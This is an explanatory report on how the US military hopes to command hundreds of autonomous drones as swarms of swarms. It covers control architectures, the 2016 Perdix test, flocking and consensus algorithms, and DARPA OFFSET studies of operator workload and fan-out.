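# Swarms of swarms: how the US military hopes to command hundreds of autonomous vehicles, and what the control software must do

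## What a swarm of swarms is, and what the US military wants from it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another to carry out a shared task. Each vehicle, whether it flies, drives or sails, is called a unit. A swarm of swarms is several swarms that a commander coordinates as one larger formation, roughly as a battalion commander directs companies and leaves individual soldiers to their sergeants. The US military has looked for ways to build such formations since at least 2022, and hopes they will let a few people, or even one, direct hundreds of units at once. Much of the difficulty is in command and control, meaning the people, procedures and software used to send orders and receive reports. An operator, the person who directs or supervises units through that software, cannot fly 300 aircraft by hand, so the software has to make many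 decisions itself.

### Swarms, salvos and light shows

Much of what the public calls a drone swarm is something simpler. In a light show, hundreds of quadcopters form a picture in the night sky, but each one only follows a preprogrammed routine, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Several so-called swarm attacks were salvos, groups of units that are launched together but do not coordinate after launch. The Lowy Institute lists strikes on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields, in which the drones neither communicated nor cooperated on the way.

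In a swarm, by contrast, each unit responds to what happens to the others. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, told The Cipher Brief that "the swarm as a whole makes decisions about how to modify its operations". If one drone drops out, another may take its place.

Sources disagree about how much adjustment a group needs to count as a swarm. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) uses a very strict definition, which excludes groups that follow a leader and even a hundred drones under one person's control. By that standard, Bates and Quick had found no true swarm anywhere in the world. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software they find missing, so the strict definition also suits her business. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, Robert Tollast's 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, treats a swarm as whatever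 lets a single operator control multiple platforms, which would include many salvos. A usable definition between the two is that a group is a swarm if its units exchange information and change course because of it, whether or not one of them leads. The number of units under one operator is then a separate question.

### Twenty units search an area

Suppose 20 units have to search a rectangle of four kilometres by five, which a planner has divided into 20 one-kilometre squares. Engineers call the problem of deciding which unit searches which square "task allocation", and there are three broad ways to solve it.

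Under central control, all 20 units report to one computer, perhaps in a vehicle at the edge of the area. The computer holds the only full map and assigns the squares. When unit 7 goes silent, the computer gives its square to whichever unit finishes first. This arrangement takes 20 radio links, and the operator can see the whole search in one place. But if the computer fails, or somebody jams its radio, the units can only finish their last order and fly home. Bates and Quick object to central control for this reason, though they grant that it is easier to scale up than the alternative.

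Under decentralised control, no single computer controls the swarm. Each unit carries its own copy of the map and sends updates to nearby units, which pass them on, forming a mesh network. A unit that has finished its square picks the nearest unclaimed one and broadcasts a claim. If two units claim the same square, a fixed rule decides which one keeps it, such as the one with the lower serial number. If a unit stops renewing its claim, the square becomes free again after a minute. If one unit is lost, the others can therefore continue the search. In 2016 the Pentagon flew about a hundred small Perdix drones with no leader.

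The drawback is that the copies of the map have to agree. When messages arrive late or not at all, two units can search the same square while another goes unsearched. As the group grows, it also becomes impractical for every unit to exchange messages with every other, because 20 units make 190 pairs and 500 units make 124,750. Designers can restrict messages to neighbours, but then information takes longer to cross the group. Bates and Quick regard agreement on a shared picture as the central problem, and argue that better AI aboard each drone will not produce it. The problem remains unsolved, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, is paying for basic work on it. In a solicitation for a programme called Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence, DARPA asks for "theory and algorithms for decentralized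 coordination" among AI agents of different kinds.

Hierarchical control splits the 20 units into four groups of five and gives each group five squares. The operator issues four orders instead of 20, and each group divides its own squares, with or without a leader. Even if every unit exchanges messages with every other unit in its group, there are only ten pairs per group, or 40 in total, plus four links to the upper level. If the third group loses two units, it reports only that it will finish late, and the upper level moves one of that group's squares to the second group. If a group loses its link to the upper level, its five units can still finish their own squares, but the upper level can no longer coordinate them with the other groups. The upper level also works from summaries, so it may not detect an error inside a group for some time.

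A swarm of swarms is a hierarchy of this sort in which each group is a swarm. Dividing 500 units into swarms of 20 would give 25 swarms. That is a lot for one person to direct, so the hierarchy may need another level between that person and the swarms.

Any of the three kinds of control can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on how much the operator decides. Suppose a unit spots what may be a stranded boat and could descend for a closer look. With a human in the loop, the unit stays at its height until the operator approves the descent. With a human on the loop, it descends by itself while the operator watches and can call it back. Approving requests takes the operator time, and 500 units can produce many of them.

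### The phrase and the missing number

The phrase "swarms of swarms" appears to have entered official use on 28 November 2022, when DARPA posted a contract notice titled *Autonomous Multi-domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS)* (2022). DARPA wanted to command "unmanned, autonomous swarms of various types (i.e., swarms-of-swarms)" through a common language. A swarm that mixes vehicle types, often from different makers, is called a heterogeneous swarm. Variety was as much a part of the idea as size. The notice promised experiments with "increasing quantities of different swarms" but didn't say how many.

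No speech, directive or budget document in the public record appears to set the often-mentioned goal of several hundred units. Stated goals have been both smaller and larger. DARPA's earlier OFFSET programme aimed for a single pilot eventually to steer 250 drones, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. For AMASS, DARPA wrote in January 2023 of missions with "thousands of autonomous entities", as quoted in The Debrief's *Pentagon Secretly Working To Unleash Massive Swarms of Autonomous Multi-Domain Drones* (2023). The Navy also appears to have wanted thousands, judging by the budget documents on which RallyPoint's *The US Navy wants swarms of thousands of small drones* is based. The Washington Times (2025) used the word "hundreds" for swarms that several companies were developing, but these are product plans, not military commitments.

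Of these figures, only the 250 is given with a number of operators. A DARPA spokesperson told The Debrief that AMASS was meant to inform later military programmes, not to become one, so the "thousands" refer to a research problem rather than a force anyone had ordered.

### Operators, bulk buying and China

The most practical motive is the shortage of people. According to *Stronger together* (2026), an article on autonomous swarms, even the smallest drone needs a crew of up to six, including maintenance staff, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. At that rate, 300 drones could tie up 1,800 people. Training does not fill such a gap quickly. Tollast, in the RUSI commentary, reports that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators and that Ukraine, while at war, trained 5,000 last year. Each operator also relies on drivers, communications specialists and engineers.

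Fan-out is the number of units one operator can handle before performance falls. Tollast recalls a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems, and adds that one operator can control 100 drones today. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the study concerned reliable control. A demonstration with 100 drones establishes that one person can direct them, but not how well that person would cope if a dozen went wrong at once.

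Meanwhile the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is buying cheap drones in bulk. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* traces the push to an executive order in June 2025 and a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the next month. The resulting plan sets aside $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army expected to deliver tens of thousands of them in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems, and spoke of going "into the millions in years to come".

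The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, opened a contest for control software in January 2026. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) gives the growth of the arsenal as the reason for needing an orchestrator, which is software that turns a commander's goal into tasks for units of different makes. In the budget request for fiscal 2027, Oliverio finds $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems and only $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, the heading closest to swarm control. That funding partly addresses the complaint Bates and Quick made a year earlier, that the Pentagon was attending to hardware and neglecting how drones work together.

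China is the third motive. DARPA justified AMASS by the "time-distance-mass advantage" of unnamed adversaries who could invade a neighbour with little warning. The Debrief took this to mean Taiwan, and it is hard to read it otherwise. An attacker close to home can bring up large forces before American ships and aircraft arrive, so DARPA proposed placing cheap swarms nearby in advance and launching them remotely. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, examined Chinese military experts' writings from 2020 to 2024 and found a similar interest in drone swarms, which could supplement, and even replace, many crewed platforms. These writings are evidence of intent, but they do not establish how many units China could coordinate at once. A large stockpile would be a danger even without coordination.

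### The case for a plain salvo

That last point also works against the swarm. If uncoordinated numbers are dangerous in Chinese hands, they may be good enough in American ones.

As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose each of the 20 units in the search example flies a fixed route over its own square and has a one in ten chance of failing. On average, two squares go unsearched. A swarm could detect the gaps and send units that had finished early. A salvo can't do this, but the planner can send two units over every square from the start, which cuts the chance of missing any given square to one in a hundred. That takes 40 units instead of 20 but no coordination software, which may well be worth it if the units are cheap. However, this calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a jammer covering one corner of the area could make both units there fail.

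Some analysts think simple drones could achieve a lot. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that affordable one-way drones with "relatively simple autonomy" could overwhelm the air defences of a Chinese invasion fleet. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged Russian strategic bombers in 2025 with 117 partly autonomous drones, which Tollast calls "swarm-like" at most. He advises against waiting for collective intelligence, because a salvo under one operator can already have some ability to respond to problems such as jamming, for example by re-routing or turning back. He argues that a fixation on fully autonomous swarms "misses near term gains".

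There are also doubts about whether swarms are feasible. The Lowy Institute notes that small drones have little room for batteries and computers, and that the link between a swarm and its operator uses a lot of bandwidth, which is scarce on a battlefield. It adds that military experiments have used small swarms in simplified surroundings.

Yet more units do not always bring better results. Tollast himself cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without good planning software, have been less efficient than smaller ones. The sceptics' best examples also involve aircraft parked on known airfields or a fleet crossing a known strait, where planners can settle most things before launch. But coordination should be worthwhile when units watch a wide area for something that moves, because the right place for each unit depends on what the others have just found. Jensen (2026),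 in *The Art of Swarming*, is more hopeful about swarms in combat. He argues that they can let armies that can no longer mass safely go on the offensive again, but he too says this depends on a clear operational concept.

### Who is in charge

The programme responsible has been replaced or renamed several times. According to Forecast International, a defence market research firm, the Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of expendable drones to counter China. Replicator was supposed to buy thousands of them quickly, but it missed a key delivery goal in August 2025. Its successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Defense One (2026) calls essentially a re-branding. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan led the group when it joined the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit in the orchestrator contest.

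On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced something larger, an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", that the Pentagon will ask Congress for the necessary legislation, and that the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level commands that direct forces from all the services. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the new command under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter in October, summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the two promised to judge success by how fast an operational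 problem gets a working solution in the field. Another body, Task Force Easy, debuted the same month to speed up the adaptation of drone technology, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*. Most recently, Project Agincourt's leaders set near-term deadlines for firming up the new command in an internal memo, which Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

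## Perdix: 103 small drones coordinating without a leader

In October 2016, years before Replicator and its successors, three Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 small Perdix drones over the test ranges at China Lake, in the California desert. The drones flew without a leader. They were all of the same type and formed a single swarm, so the test is a simple case to start from.

### The test at China Lake

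Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the first Perdix. MIT Lincoln Laboratory then adapted it for the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that looks for new uses for existing technology. According to the office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, the drone weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of about 30 centimetres and can fly for more than 20 minutes. It fits into fighter jets' flare canisters. The Air Force first dropped some from F-16s in 2014, and 20 flew as a swarm in Alaska a year later. The office then flew 103 at China Lake.

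The Department of Defense announced the result on 9 January 2017, the day after CBS broadcast film of the test. It listed three behaviours: "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". The announcement did not define them. William Roper, who ran the office, gave an example of a collective decision in CBS News' *Preview*, in which people tell the team to fly down a road and the drones divide the job among themselves. Defense Daily reported that the formations in the Pentagon's video included a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle. Self-healing seems to mean that the group adjusts when drones join or drop out. The Pentagon also counted it a success that the drones withstood ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius.

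The fact sheet compares the operator to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as surveying a field. The drones determine how to carry out a play but cannot switch to a different one, which makes the swarm easier to predict. Roper stressed that humans would always be "in the loop" in future battle networks, but he used the phrase more loosely than this report does. At China Lake, people chose the task but did not have to approve each manoeuvre.

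The public record omits much of what a commander would want to know. The Pentagon's announcement, the fact sheet and NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*, a Navy account of the filming, do not mention jamming, the number of operators, how hard they had to work, or how many drones failed. In the broadcast, 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, somebody at the range seems to count 104 drones, one more than the official total. It is also unclear whether the swarm "healed" after real failures or after the team withdrew drones on purpose. Because the drones were all alike, the test could not show whether different types can work together.

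### Three rules for a flock

The official accounts do not name the algorithms that Perdix used, but the general principles are well known. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, simulated flocks of birds with three rules, which engineers have since applied to drones:

- Separation: steer away from any neighbour that is too close.
- Alignment: turn towards the average heading of the neighbours, and match their speed.
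- Cohesion: move towards the neighbours' average position.

Suppose a drone is flying due east, on a heading of 90 degrees. Two neighbours to its left have headings of 80 and 60 degrees, and one of them is only five metres away. Alignment turns the drone left, towards their average of 70 degrees, and cohesion also pulls it left, but separation pushes it right. The software weights each rule and adds the results, and at five metres separation should outweigh the other two. Drones collide if the designer makes separation too weak, and the flock breaks up if cohesion is too weak.

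Each drone needs only the positions and velocities of those nearby, so when one fails, its neighbours drop it from their averages. Flying such a group outdoors is harder than simulating it. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) names communication and maintaining consensus as the main challenge, apart from logistics, in large flight experiments.

### Agreeing on a number

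Flocking keeps the drones together but does not settle where they should go. For that they need a common answer, and a simple way to reach one is for each drone to average its number with those of its neighbours. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a general theory of such methods, which also covers failed links and late messages. The basic rule is:

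x_i(new) = x_i + e × sum of (x_j − x_i) over neighbours

Here x_i is drone i's current number, x_j is a neighbour's number and e is the step size. Each drone adds up the differences between its neighbours' numbers and its own, then changes its number by e times the total.

Suppose three drones have to choose a meeting point on a road, and start with kilometres 0, 6 and 12. They form a line, in which the middle drone exchanges messages with both others and the outer two only with the middle one. With e = 1/3, the first step is:

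- First drone: 0 + 1/3 × (6 − 0) = 2
- Middle drone: 6 + 1/3 × ((0 − 6) + (12 − 6)) = 6
- Third drone: 12 + 1/3 × (6 − 12) = 10

So 0, 6 and 12 become 2, 6 and 10. The next step gives about 3.3, 6 and 8.7, and after five steps all three are within a kilometre of 6. They approach the average because whatever one drone adds over a link, the other subtracts, so the total stays at 18. In a line of four or more, no drone would have to collect all the numbers.

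With a step size of e = 1, the numbers 0, 0 and 12 would become 0, 12 and 0, then 12, −12 and 12, and the swings would keep growing. Any step smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has prevents this. In a line of three, the middle drone has two neighbours, so any step below one half works.

A faulty drone is harder to guard against. If the third drone keeps transmitting but its number is stuck at 12, the other two will gradually move to 12 as well, so the faulty drone ends up leading the swarm.

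### Why agreement slows in a large group

In a chain of 100 drones, information from one end needs 99 steps to reach the other. It also weakens as it travels, because each drone moves its number only part of the way towards one neighbour's, while its other neighbour's number pulls it back. Numbers spread along the chain much as heat spreads along a metal bar, where doubling the length makes the process take about four times as long. The number of steps therefore grows roughly with n², where n is the number of drones. With e = 1/3, halving the disagreement between the ends eventually takes about 21 steps in a chain of ten and about 2,100 in a chain of a hundred. At ten steps a second, 2,100 steps take three and a half minutes, a large part of a Perdix's flight.

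A better choice of weights will not remove the problem. *A lower bound for distributed averaging algorithms* (2010) considers a broad class of rules that use only the latest numbers. It proves that, on a chain of n units, every rule in this class needs more than (1/30) × n² × log(1/ε) steps, where ε is the share of the original disagreement that may remain. Olshevsky (2014), in *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization*, avoids this limit by having each unit also use its previous value, so that the time grows only in proportion to n. But his result assumes fixed links, and drones in flight keep gaining and losing links.

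More links also help. If every drone receives every other drone's number, each can work out the average in a single step. Perdix may have worked this way, since Roper said that every drone communicated with every other, though he did not say whether some messages went through relays. More links also mean more radio traffic. The drones reported their position and activity many times a second, according to Stars and Stripes. If "many" meant ten, each of the 103 drones would have received 1,020 messages a second. In Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme at the time, said that swarm size had no theoretical limit but that bandwidth limited it in practice.

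### Fifty aircraft and their ground crew

On 27 August 2015, before the Perdix test, a team from the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, had 50 small aircraft in the air at once (U.S. Navy, *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight*, 2015). A test engineer quoted by NAVAIR said that Perdix had exceeded any known launch by a factor of more than three, but its 103 drones were about twice the number in the 2015 flight.

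| | Perdix, 2016 | Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Units active at once | 103 released; number working not published | 50, for 9 minutes 45 seconds |
| Simulated units | None reported | None reported |
| People needed | Not published | Two controlling the swarm, plus ground crews |
| Levels of command | Operator, then one swarm | Operators, then two groups of 25 |
| Jamming | None reported | None reported |
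| Human interventions | Not published | One aircraft landed manually |

One of the two people at the controls, the "swarm operator", chose what the aircraft should do, while the other, the "swarm monitor", watched for technical faults. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) reports that conventional controls had kept the team from flying more than five or six aircraft, because operators became overloaded and tired. Dividing the aircraft among operators would have required more people as the fleet grew. Splitting the work by role worked for 50 aircraft, although the tasks were simple and only one aircraft behaved incorrectly.

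Many more people worked on the ground, including technicians who checked the aircraft and crews who launched and recovered them. The team expected only three out of every four aircraft to be ready, so they prepared 68. Checking them all at one station, at 20 minutes each, would have taken nearly 23 hours. The team cut each check to less than ten minutes and ran three stations at once, but still set aside nearly four hours.

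The batteries lasted about 50 minutes. Getting all the aircraft into the air took 28 minutes, at an average of 33.5 seconds between launches, so the first had used more than half its battery before the last took off. One aircraft behaved oddly and had to come down early, and the team launched a 51st to keep the number at 50. Dropping drones from jets shortens the launch, but the published accounts of Perdix do not cover the hours of preparation before it.

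In flight, the aircraft mostly followed a leader. Each one picked the highest aircraft in its group as leader, using its own record of where the others were. Chung and colleagues say this "ideally" gives a single leader, presumably because two aircraft with different records could pick different leaders. The rule needs no permanent leader, but following one aircraft is far simpler than dividing up a search.

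The team also measured how well the radio links worked; the Pentagon published no such measurements for Perdix. Every aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second. While all of them were on the ground, most received between six and ten of these messages a second from each of the others. Once half the fleet was flying, almost no messages got through between the aircraft in the air and those on the ground. With all 50 in the air, messages passed less reliably between the two groups than within them. The same laboratory later tested two consensus algorithms for sharing data over unreliable links, both in simulation and in flight (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016, *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments*).

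### From one swarm to several

Weak links between groups are a particular problem for a swarm of swarms. Suppose 100 drones form two groups of 50. Inside each group every drone exchanges numbers with every other, but only one pair of drones connects the groups. With a step size of 1/51, each group settles on its own number almost at once, but halving the difference between the groups takes about 900 steps. Agreement can take much longer when the links change. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* constructs a sequence of networks, some of them split into two such halves, on which the time to agree grows faster than any fixed power of the number of drones. The sequence is a deliberately bad case, and the paper also gives a different averaging method that avoids this slowdown.

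Nested command is another option. Each group could send its average to a coordinator, which would combine the two averages and send back the result. That takes two short messages up and two down, however many drones are in each group. But the coordinator is a kind of leader, and a group can lose contact with it. Averaging also can't settle every decision. If both groups request the same five spare drones, a person or program has to decide which group gets them.

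Nothing published about Perdix suggests that the test involved such a choice. The Naval Postgraduate School came closer, with two groups under the same pair of operators, but Chung and colleagues still listed splitting and joining groups as ongoing and future research. DARPA's AMASS programme later worked on how to give orders to several swarms at once.

The China Lake test is evidence that the bottom level of a swarm of swarms could work. If one order is enough for 103 similar drones, a commander with five such swarms could direct 515 drones with five orders. But that assumes the swarms rarely need help, and without figures for failures or the operators' workload, nobody outside the programme can tell how often they would need it. The number of vehicles one person can supervise became a central question in DARPA's OFFSET programme.

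## DARPA's OFFSET: one person supervising more than a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to let very few people control large swarms. In its programme summary, *OFFSET*, DARPA imagines small infantry units using 250 or more small aircraft and ground robots in cities. Buildings make this difficult because they hide hazards and obstruct radio signals (DARPA, 2020).

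Northrop Grumman led one team, and Raytheon BBN led the other, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT. DARPA (2017) asked each team for a control interface, a library of tactics that outsiders could add to, and a fleet of real vehicles. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists six field experiments, at sites including a New York fire department's training ground and several Army mock towns. The last took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town of 43 buildings.

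The swarms spent much of their time searching. DARPA put printed tags, similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes to stand for entrances, clues, people and hazards. A unit that came too close to certain hazards had to stop work until a "medic" revived it.

Unlike the Perdix test, OFFSET mixed several types of vehicle and changed their tasks during the trial. Researchers also measured how hard the job was for the supervisor. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but their data support a narrower answer.

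### What the commander does and what the software does

The Raytheon team named its system CCAST, for Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics, and called its operator the swarm commander. The commander wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the town as a model on a table, with a symbol for each unit.

To search the outside of a building, the commander points at it and picks a tactic called Surveil. A central program, the dispatcher, then chooses the nearest free drones with the right cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how each drone then climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. At the building it descends, sometimes to within a few metres of the ground, to read any tags, then flies back to where it started. A drone whose battery runs low can hand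 its job to another.

The commander can also pick the units individually, which gives more control but takes longer. To save time, the team prepares a mission plan beforehand, and the commander starts each stage with a single signal. On 16 November 2021, the opening stage contained eight Surveil tactics, each covering several buildings.

The commander is mostly on the loop, since units carry out a tactic without needing approval but the commander can stop them. CCAST is more centralised than Perdix seems to have been. Its units find their own way, but the dispatcher assigns their jobs, and all their messages pass through one base station, as on a mobile phone network.

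### How many units one person can look after

Researchers have a simple formula for fan-out, or how many units one operator can handle. It goes back to Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, who reasoned that people can operate more robots if each robot can work alone for longer and needs less time for its instructions. In its usual form it is:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a unit can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a unit can search alone for 60 seconds and new instructions take ten, the operator can instruct six other units before the first needs attention again. Fan-out is therefore 60/10 + 1 = 7, and the operator has no idle time.

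In practice, an operator also has to notice that a unit needs help and remember what it was doing. If this adds five seconds to each interaction, bringing it to 15, fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1 = 5. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including such delays cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where operators only handled exceptions, the cut was 36 per cent.

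CCAST lets one commander control more than five or seven units because the commander can instruct groups. If one ten-second instruction keeps 20 units busy for a minute, the original calculation gives seven groups, or 140 units. But units still get stuck individually. If each one also needs ten seconds of help every ten minutes, 140 units will make 14 requests a minute, which adds up to 140 seconds of work every minute.

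To find the real limit, add up how much of the operator's time each unit takes:

- Group instructions: 1/140
- Individual help: 10/600 = 1/60
- Total: 1/140 + 1/60 = 1/42

So the operator can handle 42 units, not 140. Bigger groups would not raise that number much, because the need to help individual units sets a limit of 60 on its own. Making the units more reliable would raise it far more. If each unit needed help only once an hour, the limit would be about 100.

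Even this sum holds only if requests arrive evenly. When a radio network fails, every unit may need attention at once, and requests to approve a target would wait in the same queue.

### Seventeen hours of measurements

Adams and colleagues studied two commanders. Both had been on the project since 2017, had helped to develop the system, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected data on 12 shifts at the final experiment, where shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours. Because of rain, four of the 12 took place in a hotel conference room with simulated units only. For the other eight, the commander worked in a cold upstairs room with no view of the swarm.

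Every five seconds an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale of up to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. The estimate combined mental effort, listening, speaking, physical effort and looking. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone and a noise meter picked up sound. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average value for looking from a model of a different job, supervising a single large drone. The neural networks that interpreted the other signals also came from research on that job.

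Of the 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, indicated overload. Each estimate covered five seconds, so those 377 add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The average estimate was 47, well inside the normal range. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and those ratings averaged only 33 on a 100-point scale.

The 3 per cent is an estimate, and the true share could be higher or lower. It relied on a fixed average for the work of looking, which could not rise when dozens of units did something unexpected. This may have hidden some of the overload, as one commander thought that looking accounted for 35 per cent of the workload, more than any other component. But stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably led the algorithm to overestimate their physical effort. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift, and the researchers filled the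 gaps with random values based on the good readings.

### What caused the overload

A third of the overload estimates came from the shift on 16 November, when important visitors were watching. The team wanted as many units moving as possible, so the commander began sorting out traffic jams by hand instead of waiting for the units to clear them. Overload accounted for 16 per cent of estimates in the first 35 minutes and under 5 per cent after most of the visitors left.

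The study's highest reading came seven minutes into that shift, when the commander was trying to work out which units were still stuck above the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their searches or run into hazards. Later the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to find out how many units were still working and how many drones needed new batteries.

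The longest spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. The radio network kept failing, and every time the team restarted it they had to restart all the vehicles too. They switched to 30 simulated units, but the commander's orders still ran into problems. The team was using far fewer units than the day before, which suggests that faults mattered more than the number of units.

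Later in the same shift, the team launched real drones in gusty weather, and some drones of the cheapest model began to crash, probably because of the wind. By then the interface had stopped updating the drones' positions. The commander could not start recalling drones of that model until about six minutes after the launch.

Picking units by hand was another burden. The dispatcher did not always separate real and simulated units, so one commander had to search the launch area for simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff. Doing this for long left that commander feeling "red lined". Both commanders also found it tiring to talk to colleagues outside the headset, especially one who switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

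*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a more controlled test, in which 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model. They were under more pressure when a task failed and they had to go back to the language model than when the swarm completed a series of tasks without help.

However, Adams and colleagues did not vary the number of units while keeping everything else the same, so their data can't show how much work each extra unit adds or how many units would be too many for a commander to handle.

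### Launches, batteries and the people outside

DARPA deliberately limited the launch area. The Raytheon team had planned for 240 vehicles at Fort Campbell, but Brown and Adams calculated that only 206 would fit at a safe distance from one another. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, a large error for drones less than 40 centimetres across. In the end the team had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, a total of 183 vehicles.

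When a drone cannot find a clear route, it hovers and tries again, which drains its battery. In the first hour on 16 November, Brown and Adams counted 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, and very few longer ones. If each had needed ten seconds of the commander's time, they would have taken 40 minutes of that hour. Most ended within 30 seconds, and the commander intervened in only some of them, for instance by moving a drone to a slightly different height.

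Before the trial, Brown and Adams simulated 800 launches of 60 drones at each of two mock towns. Spacing the drones four or five metres apart reduced the total time they spent stuck. Launching in two or three waves usually also helped, but for one set of buildings a fourth wave made the congestion worse. With too many waves, departing drones can meet earlier ones on their way back. The number of blockages was a poor measure of congestion by itself, because drones in the worst jams stayed stuck so long that fewer new blockages occurred.

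Batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and people had to change them by hand. At 15 minutes per battery, keeping all 81 of the 16 November drones in the air would have taken more than 300 changes an hour. Other staff watched for danger in the field, ran the dispatcher and set out the vehicles. A person playing the medic walked through the launch area to revive drones, but had to wait until many had landed. Adams and colleagues describe these roles but not how many people filled them.

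The commander also shared decision-making with a teammate, who chose which plans and tactics to use and could ask for a search of a particular building. Adams and colleagues therefore measured the work of turning a team's decisions into orders for the swarm, which is only part of commanding it.

CCAST's drones communicated through a central radio link, so two drones next to each other could exchange positions only if both were connected to the base station, and a building could block either connection. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) note in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that this increased the risk of collisions. They worked on Northrop Grumman's rival system, which used a mesh network instead.

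### Situation awareness and misplaced trust

Most of the worst moments had more to do with finding out what was going on than with giving orders. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and it includes perceiving what the units are doing and predicting what they will do next. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) found that both abilities played a key part in how well people performed with a swarm. They also measured people's actual awareness separately from how aware they felt, and recommend designing interfaces around actual awareness.

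One commander at Fort Campbell recalled that position reports on the interface had at times been half a minute late or more, and that the team went on assigning tasks anyway: "We were flying blind." A drone moving at ten metres a second covers 300 metres in half a minute, almost the length of the mock town. This commander knew that the displayed positions were wrong, but someone with less experience might have trusted them.

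Trust also changes fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common models, which do not make this distinction, overestimated fan-out.

In the earlier example, units can work alone for 60 seconds and instructions take ten, so one operator can handle seven units. If the operator trusts them for only 30 seconds, fan-out drops to 30/10 + 1 = 4, and much of the checking is unnecessary. An operator who trusts them for 90 seconds will take on ten units, but each will sit idle for 30 seconds in every 100. This operator seems to be doing better by controlling more units, and may not notice the idle time. CCAST's commanders had the opposite problem when they could no longer rely on the dispatcher to pick units. One said they were "stuck in the mud",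 unable to think about anything at a higher level.

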